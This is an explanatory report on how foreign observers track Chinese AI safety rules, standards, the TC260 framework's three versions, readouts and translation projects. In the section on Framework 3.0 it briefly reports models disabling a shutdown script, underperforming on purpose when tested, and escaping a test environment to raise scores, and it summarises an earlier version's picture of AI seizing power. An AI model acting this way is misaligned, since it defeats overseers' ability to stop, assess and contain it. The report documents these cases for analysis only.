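# How outside observers track AI safety work in China, and what their sources miss

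## What counts as AI safety activity in China, and who produces the evidence?

China and the United States build most of the world's advanced AI models. Chinese regulators have been writing binding rules for parts of the technology for about five years, and since 2024 official bodies have also discussed the possibility of people one day losing control of it. Chinese universities and laboratories publish research on the same problems, and Chinese companies run at least some safety tests on their models. Most people abroad who have an opinion about this work know it at second or third hand, through translated official documents, a few specialist monitors, company disclosures, foreign tests of Chinese models, think-tank studies, visits and the occasional leak.

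AI safety activity means any rule, standard, test, research paper, company practice or official statement meant to reduce harm from AI systems. The definition has to be wide, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and partly because Chinese regulators count politically unwelcome text as a harm. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, Sheehan writes that the main regulator spent most of the past five years on the political risks of AI models. It turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the behaviour of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) only in the last two years or so.

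Frontier AI risk is much narrower. It means severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses the term in nearly the same way. Many disagreements about China arise because some people count everything the regulator does under the heading of *anquan*, while others count only work on frontier AI risk and so find much less, sometimes in the same document.

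### Five things "China takes safety seriously" can mean

The sentence can refer to any of these:

- Statements. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A statement is evidence of what leaders are willing to say in public. By itself it obliges nobody to do anything.
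- Rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has issued binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. A public generative AI service must also pass a filing, meaning a registration and review with the CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe this as a double duty, since the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its service with the provincial one.
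- Standards. These are technical documents on how to build or test a system. Many are voluntary on paper, but companies lean on them to satisfy the binding rules.
- Research. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, put Chinese output at nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the preceding half-year. Whether any company uses the methods in those papers is a separate matter.
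- Company practice, which is what developers actually do before and after they release a model. This is the hardest of the five to see. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is a fair sample of what reaches the outside: a report that the company has created a top-level unit with "safety" in its remit. The work that TechNode goes on to describe is mostly data sourcing, synthetic data, cleaning and quality evaluation, so the name is weak evidence of how much safety work goes on there.

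Some documents fall between these categories. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that require developers to get better at discovering and blocking improper behaviour. That sounds like a rule, though the authorities call the document guidelines. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a long official list of AI risks first published in September 2024, is neither a rule nor quite a standard. The people who wrote it draw on it when they plan new standards.

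The five can also move in different directions, even inside one institution. Ng of Concordia AI described one such case in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical document that developers were using for the safety self-assessments required by the regulator. It advised them to pay close attention to long-term risks, including deceptive models, models that copy themselves, and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical weapons, but it contained no concrete tests for any of these. The committee then began turning the document into a national standard, and the first draft, in May, did not specify the long-term risks. In September the committee published the Framework, which discussed those risks extensively. A foreign reader who saw only the February document and another who saw only the May draft could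 have made contradictory claims about China's attitude to frontier AI risk, both confident and well sourced.

Institutions also differ from one another. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control as a real risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance because its analysts thought it unlikely in the near term. That position is defensible, but it differs considerably from what Xi said in Shanghai. The claim that "China takes safety seriously" is therefore hard to assess unless the speaker specifies which actor, which of the five kinds of activity and which risk.

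### Who does what

The same few bodies appear in almost every account. Most of what follows on the ministries comes from a guide by Sheehan, who warns that outsiders find the internal politics very hard to understand and that parts of the picture are informed speculation.

- The CAC is the main regulator of public AI services. It leads on both writing and enforcing the binding rules. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which gives it a short line to the top.
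- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led China's early AI plans and ethics principles. Since a reorganisation in 2023 it mostly advises the leadership on the direction of science and funds big national projects, with only an indirect part in AI regulation.
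- TC260 writes China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI safety standards. Sheehan places it under the CAC and expects its new working group on AI safety to become a key place where the party-state deals with frontier AI risk.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under MIIT. It runs safety assessments of AI models, for which companies register.
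- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) dates from February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, and its members present it abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Unlike those two, it does not itself test models, as Singer and colleagues found, and its exact tie to the government is unclear.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research laboratory and a member of CnAISDA. Like CAICT, it has done substantial work on safety evaluations, though Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of such evaluations is sometimes hard to judge.
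- The main model developers are four large internet companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) and five younger firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun). Several of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
- Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. It publishes the *State of AI Safety in China* reports, the latest of them in July 2026, and a regular English newsletter, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. It also runs its own tests of models. For many English readers it is the most convenient source on the whole subject, so its choices about what to count matter a good deal.

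The people and organisations that produce this evidence are closely connected. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory run evaluations under their own names and also belong to CnAISDA. Ng of Concordia AI and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Sheehan and Singer have analysed the Chinese Framework together. None of this is improper, and specialists in a narrow field are bound to meet. But when three English sources agree about China, they may all have drawn on the same few documents and conversations, so their agreement does not necessarily amount to three separate confirmations.

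### From an event in China to a belief abroad

Four things have to happen before a fact about Chinese AI safety becomes something a person in Washington or Brussels believes.

1. Someone in China does something. A ministry drafts a rule, say, or a company tests a model.
2. Someone publishes it, or part of it.
3. Someone outside China notices the publication and translates it.
4. Someone interprets it for readers who will never see the original.

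Some facts about AI safety work in China are more likely than others to reach outside observers, and the distortion this causes is called a selection effect. A blind spot is an area on which a source gives no evidence, so the lack of evidence tells an observer little. Selection effects are more dangerous than blind spots because an observer who keeps reading material with the same slant can become more confident without becoming better informed.

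Even what people do in China can depend on who is watching, as with the creation of CnAISDA. According to Sheehan, foreign policy specialists told Chinese contacts in 2024 that China would need its own AI safety institute to be considered for the new international network of such institutes. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one, which led to CnAISDA after some months of bureaucratic competition. The experts' concern may be sincere, but an observer who judges Chinese safety work mainly by CnAISDA is judging it by a body whose main job is to engage with other countries.

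Far more evidence is missing because the authorities never publish it. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently put the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the ministries. The authorities never announced this, and Sheehan could not confirm how the coordination works. This leaves a large gap in what observers can learn from official documents alone.

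Outside observers also have to notice the evidence. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security published guidance on the risks of OpenClaw, an AI agent that had become popular in China, under the title "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, AI Safety in China reported, but a foreigner searching for the words "AI safety" would probably have missed it. Readers' tastes can also affect what gets translated. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, features a CAICT research report from November 2025 because readers had picked the topic from the previous week's list. That is a reasonable way to run a newsletter, but it means that English readers see more of what already interests them.

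Observers can read the same text and still disagree about what it means. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, argued in 2025 that China cares about the same AI safety risks as Americans do. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* replied that a substantial part of the CAC's tests for Chinese models checks conformity with the Party's own definition of safety. Both can be right, since a set of tests can cover both political censorship and dangerous capabilities. They disagree about what "safety" covers, and a reader who sees only one of them will not notice the disagreement.

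A single missing step can mislead outside observers. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company tests whether its new model could help a user make a chemical weapon, finds a problem, fixes it, and tells only the regulator. Neither the company nor the regulator publishes anything, so observers abroad have nothing to notice, translate or interpret. An outsider who counts published results records zero for this company, the same as for a competitor that never ran a test.

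How much the zero should count depends on how often companies that test their models also publish the results. Suppose the outsider starts with a 50% estimate that the company tests its models. If nine in ten testing companies published their results, finding none from this company should lower that estimate to about 9%. If only one in twenty published, the estimate should barely change, falling to just under 49%. And if the company had published the repaired model's clean score but not the earlier failure, the outsider would have seen only the favorable evidence.

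A similar problem arose in October 2026, when China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relayed a Reuters report on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of 857 models released since 2021 by the nine developers listed above, only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model. The article adds that companies could have tested in private. The figure measures publication, though a hurried reader can easily mistake it for a measure of testing.

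### Why people abroad argue about it

Western debates about whether to regulate AI rely heavily on claims about Chinese conduct. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026), a Washington Post overview of the American debate, gives the fear that China will get ahead as the main argument against regulation. President Trump made that argument on 13 September 2026, a day after the head of Anthropic had called for a slower pace. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Ten days later, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged him to negotiate common guardrails with Xi, including technical means of verifying any agreement (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*).

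The argument from the race assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down if American ones did, while the argument for a deal assumes that Beijing cares enough about some of the same risks to keep its side of one. European politicians face a similar choice. In an October 2026 European Parliament debate, several members compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons, and there was broad support for cooperation that includes China (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

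These premises matter more now that the gap between the two countries' models is small. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, put the American lead at only six to nine months in June 2026. Yet people who base their arguments on China's conduct rarely use Chinese sources. None of the politicians Phillips quotes cites a Chinese rule, a Chinese standard or a test of a Chinese model. They presumably get their beliefs about China from journalists and advisers, who rely on a fairly short list of translators and monitors.

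## What do official Chinese documents show, and which can be read from abroad?

Chinese authorities publish a great deal about AI safety, and the best-known documents are free to read online. It is harder to tell how much weight each one carries, because a law, a technical framework and a speech can all call for AI to stay under human control in almost the same words. Only the law can oblige companies to comply.

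### Kinds of official text, in order of force

The order below is rough, and the boundaries between neighbouring kinds are sometimes blurred.

1. Law. The national legislature passes it, and the people and bodies it addresses must obey. In October 2025 the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. The state promises there to support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. As AI Safety in China pointed out, the article creates no new duty for AI developers.
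2. Binding regulation. Agencies such as the CAC issue these, and companies within their scope must comply. The main example is the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which covers services offered to the public.
3. Mandatory standard. This is a technical specification that companies have to follow. Its code begins with GB, while voluntary national standards carry GB/T. A mandatory standard in force since September 2025 sets out how to label AI-generated content.
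4. Voluntary standard. A company may ignore it, unless a regulator or a contract relies on it. TC260 also issues "practice guides", which rank slightly lower. One from September 2025 sorts AI emergencies into four levels of severity and describes how to respond to each.
5. Framework. It lists risks and suggests remedies, and it binds nobody. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the important one.
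6. Plan. It tells ministries and provinces what the leadership wants from them, and puts no direct duty on companies. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" policy in August 2025. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, describes the policy as a push to spread AI through the whole of society.
7. White paper. It explains the government's position, often with foreign readers in mind. The arms control white paper of November 2025 has a few passages on AI.
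8. Leader's speech. It signals priorities to officials and creates no legal duty, as with Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026.
9. Readout. This is a government's official summary of a meeting, and it records what that government wants the public to know. Both governments have issued accounts of the Xi–Trump meetings.

A document's rank is a poor guide to what it requires. The new article of the Cybersecurity Law has the highest rank of anything on the list but places no duties on developers, while the labelling standard, two steps down, specifies what a company must do. One text can also mix duties with slogans. The generative AI regulation contains a line that no company could break, which Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, translates as "the state is to maintain equal emphasis on development and security". A Chinese text's requirements are in the sentences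 that oblige a named party to do a specific thing, and there are often fewer of these than the document's length suggests.

English labels can make a Chinese document sound more binding than it is. AI Safety in China calls the September 2025 emergency guide a "standard" and describes it as requiring companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. But the document is a practice guide, which TC260's secretariat issues to spread knowledge of standards and offer practical guidance, according to the preface of a later practice guide, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft of general guidance on using AI safely. Any binding duty to report an incident has to come from a law or regulation.

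Documents at the bottom of the list still matter because officials copy from them. In his July speech, Xi called for stronger risk awareness and for AI to be secure and controllable. Two months later, the same wording appeared as a guiding principle in the third version of TC260's framework, according to the release notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

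### One framework, three versions

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The committee and the basic structure stay the same, which makes changes in content easier for outsiders to notice.

The CAC has guided the project, which has many contributors. The second version came from TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that its acknowledgements name research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The Xinhua notice for the third version lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters. The framework is therefore decent evidence of what a fairly broad group of Chinese specialists could agree to publish with the regulator's approval, but weaker evidence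 of what any one of them thinks.

Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. Its drafters warned that flaws in a base model could spread to everything built on it, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. They offered little remedy beyond calling for better assessment of how flaws spread. The Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes the problem more specifically, stating that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer has no way to repair every copy afterwards. The same paragraph also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them. In a state television programme reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said that 3.0 also lists prohibited acts for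 people who download and use open models. "Prohibited" should be read with some caution because the document has no penalties.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already warned that AI would make it easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 described in more detail how extremists might get the relevant knowledge from models that look up outside documents as they answer, and it advised developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. On 10 September 2026, four days before Version 3.0 was released, AI Safety in China headed one of its briefs with the news that the regulator had flagged both loss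 of control and the combination of AI and biology.

The treatment of loss of control has changed the most. Version 1.0 presented it as a future possibility in which AI systems copy themselves, gather resources and try to take power from people. Version 2.0 put human control first in a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. By 2026, version 3.0 was describing behaviour that had already occurred. A boxed passage covers models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that noticed a test and deliberately underperformed, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself and could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

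This is strong evidence that the drafters follow frontier AI risk closely. But the boxed passage attributes its cases to reports from within the industry and names no model or company, so it does not show that any Chinese body has looked for such behaviour in Chinese models.

Version 3.0 of the framework addresses catastrophic risk but does not put safety first. Its opening principles make promoting AI innovation the "first priority", a few lines before they call for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risk. Its list of safety risks also includes foreign export controls, because *anquan* means both safety and security, and so covers the security of China's chip supply. Anyone who simply counted the risks in the framework would give export controls the same weight as a model that deceives its testers.

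#### Who is it for?

If the framework exists mainly to impress foreigners, it is a poor guide to what Chinese regulators will do next. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was aimed mainly at readers in China. Its reference to China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its official English translation suggest a foreign audience. But TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and the first version had led to work on domestic standards.

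Version 3.0 fits that reading only partly. TC260 again timed the release for the opening of cybersecurity week, on 14 September 2026, but this was also less than two weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington. AI Safety in China analyzed the new text partly as evidence of China's position before the talks. The document could easily serve both purposes. Its appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which takes up nine pages in Chinese, probably wasn't written only for diplomats.

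#### Did binding standards follow?

The guidance has led to finished standards in one area, the labelling of AI-generated content. TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 four months after its release, and the labelling standards were in effect by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer take this as a sign that China turns such guidance into binding tools much faster than the United States does.

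This example is weaker evidence of the framework's influence than it first appears. The CAC had already required labels on some synthetic content in its 2022 rules on deepfakes, so a labelling standard might well have come without the framework. Labelling also has more to do with misinformation and content control, the regulator's oldest concerns, than with weapons or loss of control. A mandatory standard that made developers test whether their models could help with biological weapons or resist shutdown, for example, would be better evidence.

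Slower work on formal standards continues below that level. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write one for grading AI risks. In May 2026 its working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards at a Shanghai meeting attended by more than 350 representatives from over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Companies affected by the guidance also help to write it. The drafters of the January 2026 practice guide include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group and Xiaomi, as well as two large state banks and the CAC's data and technology centre. This probably makes the guidance more workable, but it also gives the companies a chance to soften it, and the published text doesn't show which of them argued for what.

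A non-binding text can still put pressure on a company. In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law in Beijing, says that 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. According to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since its rules on generative AI, and it keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. On that account, observers who look only at new regulations will underestimate how active the CAC is, while those who treat each new version of the framework as a regulation will overestimate it.

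The most useful official evidence about practice may be an admission that compliance testing still has gaps. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre made it in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on China National Radio's website. Wang said China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. Officials have little reason to invent a weakness in their own system, so the remark deserves more trust than a general assurance. In the same article, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said the intended remedy was for companies to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results and regulators to carry out spot checks. Li gave no figures for how often any of these happens.

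### Documents that disagree

CAICT released a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025, and the State Council Information Office released the arms control white paper three days later. Although both are official publications, they differ widely in emphasis. AI Safety in China summarised both.

The CAICT report ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. It scores risks on the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Harms that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems come first. Data leaks through chatbots in certain industries get a medium rating because they are frequent but not very severe. Loss of control over AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) scores very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity. The report still recommends long-term monitoring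 and technical preparation for it.

Whether the ranking makes sense depends on how the three scores combine. If CAICT multiplied severity by likelihood, a 1% chance of a harm a thousand times worse than a data leak would count ten times as much as a leak that was sure to happen. Loss of control therefore ranks low either because CAICT gave it a very small probability or because it chose to favour problems that regulators can work on now. The second would be normal for a testing body under an industry ministry. People who worry about loss of control would object that preparation has to begin before the technology is mature, since afterwards may be too late.

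CAICT's tests match its priorities, with numbers for cyber misuse and hardly any for loss of control. Alongside the report, it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and it found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, also observes in the report, as critics abroad often do, that foreign evaluations concentrate more on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones look more at whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

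The CAICT report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China found this surprising, because the president of CAICT had stressed such risks in public. The arms control white paper describes the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters do not mention AI as a source of danger.

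Framework 2.0, published two months before the white paper, shows that the Chinese government worries about AI and biological weapons. A foreign reader who saw only the white paper could conclude otherwise, because it raises AI's link to chemical weapons but not to biological weapons or cyberattacks. AI Safety in China suggests that the drafters may have singled out chemical weapons to highlight a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body that oversees the global ban.

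The same month, a committee of experts released a report at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report called for international emergency procedures, including a halt to a model's deployment if catastrophic risks came to light. The official readouts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address AI safety. The report is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think, because about 40 Chinese and international experts contributed to it and a Cambridge academic co-led it. The readouts are better evidence, but they show only what officials chose to stress at one event.

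An omission from a single Chinese document usually means little, because each document is written under a particular remit and for a particular occasion, and subjects outside those are left out. An omission starts to matter when the document was meant to cover the subject, or when the subject disappears from one version of a text to the next, as the long-term risks did from TC260's draft standard in May 2024.

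### One meeting, two accounts

Readouts are the least binding official documents, but foreign journalists quote them constantly. They are easiest to judge when two governments describe the same conversation.

Xi and Trump met in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese side, Xi said that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. AI Safety in China reported that the American side did not acknowledge any discussion of AI. Both accounts could be accurate, since Xi may have mentioned AI only briefly and American officials who cared mostly about trade may have thought the remark too minor to report. AI Safety in China interpreted the remark as a possible sign that Beijing wanted to revive the official AI dialogue, last held in May 2024.

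After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* shows that the ministry was answering a reporter's question at a routine briefing. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, instead spoke of coming talks on "AI protocols" and counted them among the visit's three most important achievements, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The two descriptions overlap, but a protocol suggests agreed procedures, while a dialogue commits the parties only to meet.

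The White House gave the first detailed account of the AI agreements at the September 2026 summit in Washington, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to adopt the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which relayed the White House version. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) added that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November.

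ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted that Beijing did not immediately comment, so a reader that Friday night could have suspected the White House of exaggerating. By Saturday afternoon, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cited both governments for the incident channel, but still cited only the White House for the agreement on the term "super intelligence".

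The incident channel is therefore the best confirmed of these results, because both sides have publicly endorsed it. The new term is better treated as the American account until a Chinese text confirms it. The delay of about a day is a reason to distrust early reports that one side "said nothing" about AI, since its officials may not have published yet.

### What can a reader abroad open?

The most prominent documents are the easiest to get. The CAC hosts Framework 3.0 as a single file, with the full Chinese text followed by an English translation of about 80 pages. A European project that tracks Chinese standards has republished the official English text of version 1.0. The January 2026 practice guide is harder to access because it is in Chinese and its preface refers readers to TC260's own website, but a Chinese financial site has a copy. Such copies keep a document available if the original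 is removed, but they don't make it more credible.

#### The filing lists

Since 2024, the CAC has published lists of the generative AI services that have completed its filing process. Each entry gives the name of the model or service, the company, the province, a filing number and a date. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 such services. Outside observers can use the lists to see which companies have completed the process and when.

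The lists leave out nearly everything a safety researcher would want to know, including test results, the questions a model failed and the changes a company made before it passed. They also leave out rejected applications, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from them. The 302 successful filings could have come from 310 applications, which would make the review look like a formality, or from 3,000, which would make it look like a severe filter.

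Absence from the list is also hard to interpret. The company might have failed the review, might still be waiting for an answer, or might not need to file because it offers the model only to foreign customers or uses it only internally. Because the review focuses heavily on political content, a filing number is weak evidence that anyone has tested whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks.

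#### Blocked sites, closed databases and deleted posts

Some Chinese government websites do not open for visitors outside the country. Blocking visitors based on their connection's location is called geo-blocking. A single failed attempt is weak evidence of it, because the server may be down, the address may have changed, or a network along the way may be at fault. To separate these causes, a researcher has to load the same page at roughly the same time from several foreign countries and from inside China, then repeat the test over some days. A page that reliably opens in China and reliably fails elsewhere is probably geo-blocked. Even then, the motive is uncertain, since an administrator may block foreign traffic as a crude defence against hackers.

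Geo-blocking probably matters less for the framework than for local documents, because national documents are copied in many places. A provincial regulator's notice about local AI filings may exist only on the regulator's own site, and if that site blocks foreign traffic, few people abroad will learn that the notice existed.

Chinese databases have also become harder to access from abroad. In April 2023 CNKI, the largest Chinese academic database, suspended many foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and census data. Around the same time, foreign subscribers to Wind, a financial data service, lost access to some information on Chinese companies. For AI safety, the restrictions mostly affect evidence of what organizations do in practice. A doctoral thesis may describe how a laboratory tests its models, and company records may show who owns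 a firm that sells safety evaluations. Public procurement notices would also be useful, because a tender for a testing system shows that an institution plans to spend money on it. Foreign observers can still easily read the work that Chinese researchers publish in English, which is the work those researchers want an international audience to see.

Posts on Chinese social media are the least durable source. The CAC announced Framework 3.0 on its WeChat account, and Xinhua reprinted the notice the same day, so the notice would survive if the original post were deleted. A company's post about a safety test has no such backup, so if the company deletes it before anyone abroad saves a copy, later observers may find no trace of the test.

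## How does Chinese material reach English readers, and what is lost on the way?

Even when a document stays online, most of the people abroad who argue about it cannot read it in Chinese. They depend on a small group of projects that translate or summarise Chinese texts into English. Mistranslation probably loses less than three other problems do. Translators can take on only a few texts, some Chinese words have no single English equivalent, and English versions rarely include the background that a Chinese official would take for granted.

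### Who translates, and how do they choose?

- ChinAI is the newsletter of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Readers vote on some of the texts he translates. Everyone gets the same issues, and those who can afford it pay. Issue 261 came out in April 2024, and ChinAI had reached issue 351 a little under two years later, so it appears nearly every week.
- CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, has its own translation team, sends some work to outside translators and takes requests from the public. Safety standards are only part of the load. CSET also translates industrial policies, for example on brain-computer interfaces, and the Communist Party's priorities for the next Five-Year Plan.
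- Interpret: China is an archive at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In choosing texts, CSIS looks at who wrote and published them, how widely people cite them, whether they give the official line or a new argument, and whether the authors meant to send a signal. CSIS set up the archive in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and Carnegie still supports it.
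- DigiChina, at Stanford University, has translated and explained Chinese technology policy since 2017, with the Ford Foundation as its main funder. It seems to have shifted towards analysis. In June 2026 the top item on DigiChina's home page was six months old.
- China Law Translate hosts free English versions of Chinese laws. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School founded it, and it was still running when he spoke to a business magazine for The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China’s AI Industry* (2025).

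Two American foundations, Ford and Carnegie, pay for a noticeable part of the Chinese material available in English. If either stopped funding it, the supply of translations could shrink even if nothing had changed in China.

Newsletters cover some of what these projects leave out. Concordia AI's newsletter focuses on safety. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit that works on international cooperation over extreme AI risks, publishes the China AI Bulletin every two weeks. According to *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, it will cover company releases, safety papers, governance at home and abroad, and export controls. Recode China AI is another newsletter about AI in China.

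The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) started AI Under Heaven in July 2026. Its author, Alex Colville, had spent the previous two years writing China Chatbot, the newsletter that disputed Jack Clark's view of Chinese safety rules. A reader who finds both titles in a footnote may not realise that one analyst wrote both.

Newsletters come out faster and cover more material than full translations, but they offer only a summary and at most a link to a Chinese page. Readers who can't read Chinese have to trust the summary.

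### The texts that nobody picks

Almost any sensible rule for choosing what to translate favours national laws, leaders' speeches and reports from well-known institutions. A provincial notice or a WeChat post by a company's safety team would do badly under CSIS's criteria, because few people cite them and nobody regards them as the official line. Readers have similar tastes. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding wrote that he had hoped readers would vote for an article about people who resist AI, but they overwhelmingly chose a government think tank's report on AI governance.

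*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, an academic study, compared 335 Chinese texts from the CSIS archive with their English translations and found little systematic divergence. The slant came mainly from the choice and framing of texts, which repeatedly presented China as a security competitor or a rising economy, so checking the translations against the Chinese would probably miss most of it. The archive covers much more than AI, and a comparison with the texts that CSIS passed over would give a better idea of how strong the slant is.

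Western coverage of Chinese scientists is also uneven. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo because all three had been vocal about AI safety but had received less Western coverage than some of their colleagues. Huang and Zhou were prominent figures who headed the state-backed AI laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai.

#### The hub that no English outlet covered

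In July 2026 the College of AI at Tsinghua University opened a hub for AI safety research, and Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, travelled to Beijing to see it. The day-long launch took place a few days before the big AI conference in Shanghai. The hub's five-member founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua to help lead it. Speakers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where AI safety researchers from different organisations work side by side. They plan to bring foreign researchers to Beijing for a period and to pay for their own students to go abroad. The organisers said the money came from neither the government nor the university, and Labenz guessed that it was philanthropic.

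Labenz could find almost nothing in English about the launch of the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub. The show-notes team for The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* then searched in both languages and found no English coverage, only an announcement in Chinese by Tsinghua University. Tsinghua had listed it among its news on 21 July, under a headline that means roughly "Launch ceremony of the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub and international academic symposium on AI safety successfully held".

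The organisers were open about the hub. Some of the speeches were in English, and they had invited an American podcaster. Yet before the podcast came out, an analyst abroad could have looked quite carefully for new AI safety institutions in China and missed this one, at one of the country's best universities. The podcast is now a kind of English coverage, and a failed search can't rule out an earlier English report.

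Labenz contrasted this with a large Chinese technology company that, by his account, uses an AI agent to read American AI safety discussion and write a daily report on it. He had promised his contacts anonymity, so others can't easily check the story.

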